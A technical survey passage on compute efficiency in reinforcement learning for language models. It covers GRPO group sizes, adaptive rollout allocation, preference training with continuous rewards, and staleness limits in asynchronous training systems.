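*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with groups of two, the smallest size that allows a comparison. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the right one gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1. If both are right or both are wrong, the pair has no effect. At this size, GRPO is very similar to DPO on newly sampled pairs.

Wu and colleagues argue that although two rewards give a poor estimate of the average, the errors cancel over many pairs. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a right answer gets an average advantage of 1 − p and a wrong answer gets −p. Large groups give the same values divided by √(p(1 − p)).

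That factor changes how much each problem counts. The average update is proportional to p(1 − p) with groups of two, but to √(p(1 − p)) with large groups. A problem that the policy solves 1% of the time therefore gets 20% as much weight as one it solves half the time when groups are large, but only 4% as much with pairs. Wu and colleagues leave open which weighting is better.

They trained three models on one or two collections of maths problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over five maths benchmarks. "DAPO" is a subset of a problem collection of that name.

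| Model and training problems | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, 2 vs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 vs 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 vs 9.3 |
| DS-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 vs 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 vs 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 vs 17.7 |

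Groups of two used an eighth as many responses as groups of 16 and took about a fifth of the time. Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, but that figure includes what the models could do before training. Measured by improvement over the starting model, groups of two kept about 94% on average, and 85% for DS-1.5B. They scored lower in 19 of the 25 comparisons of average accuracy on individual benchmarks, so the loss is small but probably real.

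The team also argues that small groups don't neglect hard problems. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, whether they all come at once or in eight visits of two. If the policy improves between visits, spreading the attempts out does better. But this argument assumes equal total attempts, which the runs in the table didn't have, and two attempts give only a 2% chance. On AIME 2025, a hard competition, DS-1.5B solved 46.8% of problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of two, and 56.4% after training with groups of 16. Qwen 7B trained on MATH showed the opposite, so the evidence is mixed.

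In a longer run on MATH, Wu and colleagues replaced any pair whose two responses earned the same reward. Groups of two then reached higher accuracy than groups of 16 in less time. Replacement matters more as the policy improves, because at a 90% success rate, 82% of pairs have equal rewards.

### How far do these results agree?

The budget explains much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues also found that small groups do best in short runs, which is consistent with groups of two getting most of the improvement from an eighth of the responses. Tan and colleagues found that small groups were better at low budgets and large groups were better when compute was ample. BroRL's large groups fit this pattern too, since that run started from a model that had already stopped improving.

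Two of the studies suggest that the best number of candidates is lower for harder problems. Groups of five had their largest advantage on the hard problems in Bansal and colleagues' study, and the best N was lower on the hard set in Cheng and colleagues' study.

Many other papers compare group sizes after a fixed number of updates, which favours large groups because they use more compute. In *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned to search the web for answers. Its accuracy was 24.8% with one response per question, 32.4% with four, 34.2% with eight and 34.9% with 16, so the last doubling added 0.7 points. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), sampling four times as many responses per update raised a 14-billion-parameter model's peak accuracy, averaged over seven maths benchmarks, from 56.0% to 59.6%,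 but left an 8-billion-parameter model at about 49%. In a code-generation test in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), groups of 8, 12 and 16 finished within 0.3 points of each other.

Cheng and colleagues found that small groups level off at a lower reward, while Bansal and colleagues found that small and large groups peak at similar rewards. The learning rate, the much smaller model or the easier school-level problems could each explain this disagreement, and no experiment separates their effects. A team with a short run can reasonably start with a small group, but it should test a larger one before concluding that the policy has stopped improving.

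### Giving some prompts more candidates than others

So far every prompt has received the same number of candidates. With right-or-wrong rewards, this wastes many of them. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all N answers get the same reward is

$$
p^N + (1-p)^N.
$$

If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that eight independent attempts all succeed or all fail is under 1% when p is 50%, but 66% when p is 5% or 95%. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example with eight attempts per problem. A problem that the policy solves on its second attempt gets more attempts than it needs, while one that it would solve on its tenth produces no signal.

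Groups that are too small have the same problem. *Search-E1* (2026) reports that cutting groups from five responses to three lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, because groups of three often contained only successes or only failures.

DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, keeps every update informative by generating extra groups and discarding those whose responses all received the same reward. In one experiment in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, DAPO sampled 49,152 responses per update to train on 16,384. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8% accuracy with DAPO and 45.9% with GRPO, which generated only the 16,384 responses it trained on. Adaptive methods try to avoid generating the responses that DAPO would discard.

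**Stopping after a success.** *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that samples responses to each problem in stages, stopping once one is correct or after eight. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method sampled about seven responses for problems the policy usually failed and about four for those it usually solved, with an average of 5.7.

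The method generated 29% fewer responses than GRPO with eight per problem and 4.2 times fewer than DAPO. Generation took about 200 seconds per step, compared with 250 for GRPO and 500 for DAPO. Time fell less than the number of responses, as expected from the long tail of slow responses. Average accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 42.2% for GRPO and 42.9% for DAPO. The method also reuses old correct answers when every new one is wrong, so the accuracy doesn't come from early stopping alone.

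When the first stage on an easy problem contains only correct answers, stopping after a success saves the remaining attempts, but the group still gives the policy no training signal.

VIGOR, the method in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, starts with a few responses per problem, then samples more for the problems whose rewards vary most. For example, it could sample two responses for each of 512 problems, four more for the half whose rewards vary most, and eight more for the half of those that vary most. The average is six responses per problem, but a quarter of the problems get 14.

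On maths, VIGOR reached a target accuracy with up to 2.3 times fewer responses than the methods it was compared with. On code generation, it matched GRPO's final result with 1.49 times fewer responses. The first selection is necessarily crude, though, because two answers to a problem with a 50% success rate are both right or both wrong half the time, so half of the most useful problems look useless at first. Each stage also has to wait for its longest responses to finish.

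*C-GRPO* (2026) uses a calibrated statistical rule to decide how many responses to generate for each problem. On GSM8K it averaged 10.4 responses per problem instead of 32 and scored 2.4 points higher than GRPO. That difference is within the noise of a single run, so accuracy was about equal with about a third as many responses.

Skipping prompts that are unlikely to produce a contrast between responses saves the compute of generating those responses. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) predicts which problems will produce a contrast before training starts. A 3-billion-parameter model answers every problem 16 times, and its success rate gives a first estimate of the difficulty for the 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's own results then update the estimate.

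The method accounts for how uncertain each estimate is. If the policy is known to solve a problem half the time, eight attempts have a 99.2% chance of including both a success and a failure. If the estimate of one half is based on evidence equivalent to only four attempts, the chance is about 89%, because the policy might nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

Adding ThinkPrior to DAPO reduced the number of responses generated over 60 updates by 10.6%, from 8,256 to 7,381, with the same accuracy on MATH500. GRESO and MoPPS, which learn only from earlier training results, didn't waste fewer groups than random selection in the first ten updates because they had too little history to learn from.

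The preparation took 4,000 responses from the smaller model and saved about 875 from the policy in one run. If the responses are equally long, the preparation takes about twice as many operations as one run saves, so the method breaks even after about two runs on the same problems.

### What changes with continuous rewards?

Responses to open-ended prompts in preference training rarely succeed or fail clearly. A reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score, so groups without a contrast are very rare, and the savings from avoiding them don't carry over directly. The corresponding problem is a group whose scores differ by less than the reward model's typical error.

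GRPO with groups of two works badly on pairs with nearly equal rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, so scores of 0.70 and 0.71 have the same effect as scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Wu and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong rewards and left continuous rewards to future work. With a noisy reward model, a team would need to skip pairs with small gaps or use a loss that accounts for the size of the gap.

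Early stopping can still work if it uses the expected improvement instead of a correct answer. If the best candidate so far lies z standard deviations above the prompt's mean, one more candidate raises the best reward on average by

$$
\sigma\left[\varphi(z) - z\,(1-\Phi(z))\right],
$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. This is 0.083σ when z is 1 and 0.0085σ when z is 2. A prompt whose best candidate is still mediocre therefore gains about ten times as much from another attempt. In practice, the program has to estimate the mean and σ from a few samples, and sampling until a high score appears also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake.

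The idea of generating more candidates for prompts with varied outcomes is easier to apply here. The expected best reward lies σ × E_N above the prompt's mean, so a prompt with twice the spread should get roughly twice as many candidates. This holds only if the spread reflects differences in quality, because a prompt on which the reward model is erratic would also get extra candidates.

An extra candidate also takes less compute with best-versus-worst selection than with GRPO. GRPO normally trains on every response, so each candidate takes 3.2 × 10¹³ operations in the running example, including generation. With best-versus-worst selection, an extra candidate only has to be generated and scored, which takes half as many operations with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and about a quarter as many with a 0.4-billion-parameter one. Preference training may therefore be able to use group sizes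 that would take too much compute in GRPO. But only two responses per prompt enter the loss, so the extra candidates can't provide the broader training signal that Cheng and colleagues credit for the success of large groups.

Their budget rule could still apply, since interference between prompts doesn't depend on how the rewards are calculated. But large groups help on hard problems mainly by turning up a rare correct answer. That benefit has no close equivalent for a request such as a condolence letter, where most attempts are at least usable.

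Direct evidence on open-ended prompts is scarce. *GD²PO* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be both helpful and safe, using a group-based method related to GRPO. After 100 updates, groups of eight gave better overall results than groups of four, but they had also used twice as many responses. The experiment didn't include a fair comparison, in which the smaller groups would get twice as many prompts. Xiao and colleagues, who found that preference training gained little from very large pools of responses, also kept the set of prompts fixed.

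## Can older responses be reused to save generation?

Selection reduces the compute needed for training, but not for generation and judging. In the running example, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and best-versus-worst selection, those two stages make up 91% of the round's operations. A team can do less of both by training on each response more than once. If it generated candidates for only half of the 60,000 prompts and used each pair twice, the amount of training would stay the same, but the round's total would fall from 3.4 × 10¹⁹ to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

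A team can also generate new responses while it trains on earlier ones. This doesn't reduce the amount of computation, but it shortens the run because fewer GPUs sit idle. With either approach, the policy learns from responses that an older version of it produced, so the saving depends on how outdated the responses can be before training suffers.

### From fresh samples to a fixed dataset

Many training systems generate responses with a separate copy of the policy, called the generator, and periodically refresh it with the newest weights. Let s be the number of updates between refreshes.

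| Schedule | s | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples for every update | 1 | The *DeepSeekMath* run |
| New samples every several updates | 5 to 100 | Semi-online DPO |
| One batch per round | About 310 | SPPO, with batches of 64 prompts |
| Fixed dataset | Never refreshed | The original DPO |

A larger s doesn't have to mean fewer responses, but it lets the generator work through the prompts for many updates in one go.

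Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared most of this range using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their offline run, the starting model generated all the responses. For open-ended training, they used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, scored the responses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and paired the best with the worst. For maths, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two open-ended benchmarks in the table.

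| Training | s | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

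On maths, refreshing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update, while offline DPO achieved only about half the gain of online DPO. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO achieved about a quarter of online DPO's gain, or just under half according to an older GPT-4 judge. The model trained with a refresh every 10 updates (s = 10) scored low on Arena-Hard, but this may be a quirk of the judge, because the older judge rated that model almost level with online DPO.

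The instability at s = 100 on open-ended prompts doesn't show that open-ended training is inherently less tolerant of staleness, because the maths runs had far more problems and different training settings. With only 1,000 open-ended prompts, the policy went through the whole set in 32 updates, so it would have seen every prompt about three times before the generator changed. The team also picked the open-ended checkpoint with the best validation reward, which would hide any decline later in a run.

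### Why online DPO tolerates stale responses

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested several losses on summarising Reddit posts. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters. It labelled the data for a smaller reward model, which guided training, and it scored the final summaries against human-written ones. Each run made 256 updates on batches of 512. The policy generated new responses once every s updates, with s between 1 and 64, so at s = 64 it generated only four times.

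The team first trained a 410-million-parameter policy with PPO. Results for s = 1 and s = 2 were similar, but the win rate fell as s grew further. They also measured *drift*, how far the policy had moved from the starting model, by how improbable the new summaries were under the starting model. Every PPO run followed roughly the same curve of win rate against drift, but the runs with stale data had not moved as far along it.

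PPO did best with fresh samples, but online DPO kept much more of its performance as s increased. At s = 64, it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. This might be because online DPO samples two responses per prompt, while PPO samples one. To check, the team also tried fine-tuning on the better of two sampled responses. That method lost performance with stale data too, so they suspect that DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one.

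DPO's loss may also make older responses easier to reuse because, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, it makes no assumption about which model produced them. A comparison such as "this summary is better than that one" remains true after the policy changes. PPO and GRPO, however, estimate how the current policy's expected reward would change, so old samples distort the estimate.

Larger policies tolerated staleness better. With 410 million parameters, the online DPO runs at s = 16 and s = 32 ended far from the best result, but with 2.8 billion, even the run at s = 64 came close to it. Using a larger reward model did not have this effect. This is encouraging for 8-billion-parameter policies, although 256 updates is a short run.

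### Generating and training at the same time

Noukhovitch and colleagues then built an asynchronous system. While some GPUs train the policy on one batch, others generate the next batch with the weights from before that update, so each batch is one update old when the policy trains on it.

The tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot, with one H100 generating responses and seven training, and a 1-billion-parameter model learning school-level maths. The comparison runs divided the GPUs in the same way but alternated between generating and training. The table gives seconds per update.

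| Run | Generation | Training | In sequence | Overlapped, ideal | Overlapped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, 8B | 21 | 33 | 54 | 33 | 39 |
| Maths, 1B | 12.2 | 12.8 | 25.5 | 12.9 | 15.1 |

When generation and training overlap, each update takes at least as long as the slower stage. The two stages took almost the same time in the maths run, so it came closest to the maximum twofold speed-up. Both runs lost a few seconds per update, partly because the GPUs had to exchange new weights and responses.

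Overlap didn't reduce quality. According to GPT-4o, the chatbot beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time both with and without overlap, and the maths model scored 52.6% with it and 52.2% without. The paper's main table shows overlap cutting the chatbot's running time by 38%, from 230 to 142 minutes. An appendix gives 213 and 154 minutes, a saving of 28%, which matches the seconds per update. With PPO, which spent longer on training, overlap saved only 12%.

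These comparisons overstate the benefit of overlapping, because in the sequential runs seven GPUs sat idle while one generated. If all eight could share both stages perfectly, generation would take 2.6 seconds and training 28.9, for a total of 31.5, slightly less than the ideal overlapped time. Real systems can't share the work perfectly, but Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous software would probably outperform their setup.

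Long responses are the main reason that perfect sharing fails. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, a report on Alibaba's ROLL Flash training system, derive upper limits on the time per batch. Let G and U be the times for generation and updates if the work were spread evenly over all GPUs, L the time for the longest response, and d the number of updates by which the generator may lag. With the best division of GPUs, the limits are

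$$
T_{\text{sequence}} \le G + U + L, \qquad T_{\text{overlap}} \le G + U + \frac{L}{d+1}.
$$

Suppose G is 40 seconds and U and L are 30 seconds each. The limit is 100 seconds when the steps run in sequence, 85 with d = 1, 80 with d = 2 and 73 with d = 9. It can never go below 70, so a lag of one update provides half of the possible saving. Lu and colleagues also found in experiments that a small lag was often enough for nearly the full speed-up.

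The formula also shows why overlap helps less in a method like SPPO, which has to wait for the longest response only once per round.

### When one stage is slower than the other

If generation is the slower stage, the training GPUs sit idle some of the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used that time to make two or three updates on each batch instead of one. For the same number of generated responses, this raised the win rate of the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter policies. But at all three model sizes tested, the policy drifted further from the starting model to reach a given win rate, and such drift can make the reward model's scores less reliable.

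If training is slower than generation, the generating GPUs have spare time, so sampling more candidates adds little or no delay. In the 2.8-billion-parameter run, training on three GPUs took twice as long as generation on one, so the team sampled four responses per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and worst. The reward gap within a pair roughly doubled, close to the 1.8-fold increase expected if rewards were normally distributed.

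With these wider gaps, training progressed so much faster that the team halved both the learning rate and the number of updates. The policy reached the same win rate in just over half the time, about 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous run. Each update used twice as many candidates, but there were half as many updates, so the total number of candidates was the same and the saving came from training on half as many pairs. The policy again drifted more, though the difference was smaller for larger policies.

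Two results on maths support training on only one pair of answers per problem when training is the bottleneck. Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled four answers per problem and compared online DPO, which trained on the best and worst, with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that trained on all four. When generation and training did not overlap, online DPO took 218 minutes and scored 52.2%, while RLOO took 385 minutes and scored 50.0%. The methods also use different losses, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss and found that averaging it over every pairing of a correct with an incorrect answer performed about the same as training on one random pair.

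### When does stale training break down?

The 2026 evidence comes mostly from GRPO and similar methods on maths. These methods usually compensate for staleness with an *importance weight*, the probability of a response under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. A response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more probable, the response's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

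A few such responses can dominate an update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the *effective sample size*,

$$
\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},
$$

where w_i is the weight of response i. If one response in a batch of 64 has a weight of 145 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 2. The gradient is then nearly as noisy as if the batch contained only two responses. In their runs, this number collapsed shortly before the reward did.

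Capping the weights delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With the usual corrections, most runs failed at lags of 10 or 12 updates. The paper's method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and changes the reward baseline to reduce noise. Training with VCPO stayed stable at a lag of 128 updates. The next table compares it with synchronous training.

| Task | Allowed lag | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO |
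|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 10 | 143.2 | 89.6 | 38.4% | 41.9% |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 134.4 | 92.8 | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 420.2 | 168.9 | 26.7% | 27.8% |

The saving on AIME looks largest partly because that run stopped after 220 updates instead of 300. Per update, VCPO used 45% fewer GPU-hours. On this task, where responses can reach 12,000 tokens, a run with capped weights collapsed at a lag of only two. The team also reports that the speed-up stops growing by a lag of 10, so stability at a lag of 128 adds a safety margin but no further saving.

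Counting updates does not fully measure staleness, because the size of each update matters too. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both s and the learning rate η while training Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on maths, without any special correction for staleness. The table shows the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

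| s | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when s × η, where η is the learning rate, was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. This makes sense because the learning rate limits how fast the policy's weights can move away from the generator's. A team that doubles s should therefore roughly halve the learning rate, which may offset some of the time saved.

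Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended on η, not on s. However, the team could place a collapse only at a refresh of the generator, so at s = 32 the possible times were multiples of 32. This coarse measurement partly explains why the rows agree exactly. *GAC* (2026) instead reports earlier collapse at higher staleness for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, around update 220 at a staleness of 8, 150 at 16 and 130 at 32.

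Early results can be misleading in either case. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run with a lag of 8 peaked at a benchmark score of about 0.34, above the 0.30 of a run with a lag of 1, but fell to 0.14 by step 449. Comparing the two only near that peak would have led to choosing the worse setting.

These limits don't apply directly to preference training. In the summarisation experiments, online DPO started with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and still learned at s = 64. Their product is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times the level at which Song and colleagues saw GRPO collapse. The models, batches and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the other evidence that DPO tolerates more staleness. The unstable run at s = 100 shows that DPO also has a limit on open-ended prompts, but nobody has measured it in the same way.

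### How production systems limit staleness

Asynchronous training is now common in large reinforcement learning runs. DeepSeek uses it for nearly all of its own, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully asynchronous run on about 10,500 GPUs that generated more than 100 million responses in four weeks.

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit on each response's age, which ROLL Flash counts from the version of the policy that started the response. DORA, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, runs several versions of the policy at once, so the version that starts a response also finishes it. The system retires the oldest version only after training has received all of that version's responses, so none are thrown away for being slow (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *DORA*).

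With a 32-billion-parameter model, DORA processed up to 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. With limits of one and three versions, training reward stayed close to the synchronous run's, though it rose somewhat more slowly with three. That test covered only 100 steps, too few to reveal a collapse as late as those in *GAC*. Meituan's default use of the system since 2025, including for a model with about 500 billion parameters, is better evidence of stability.

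DeepSeek pauses unfinished responses when new weights arrive and continues them with the updated policy, so a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. It also limits how far the training data may depart from the current policy and excludes tokens that are too old from the loss.

Limiting the amount of unfinished work is a weaker safeguard. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) notes that such a limit doesn't strictly bound the age of every response. One slow response can stay in the queue while hundreds of others pass through.

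In asynchronous generation, short responses also finish early and dominate the first batches, so DeepSeek's system can discard some of them to keep the policy from overfitting to short answers.

Generating more candidates per prompt lengthens the wait for best-versus-worst selection, which can't start until the whole group is finished. If 2% of responses are very long, as in the maths runs that Zhao and colleagues measured, a group of five has a 10% chance of containing at least one, but a group of 32 has a 48% chance. The candidates that finish early then grow stale before the group is complete. DeepSeek had a related problem when its system started a new prompt only after a whole group had finished, since generation often stalled on the last few responses. The system now starts a new prompt as soon as enough individual responses have finished, whichever groups they belong to.
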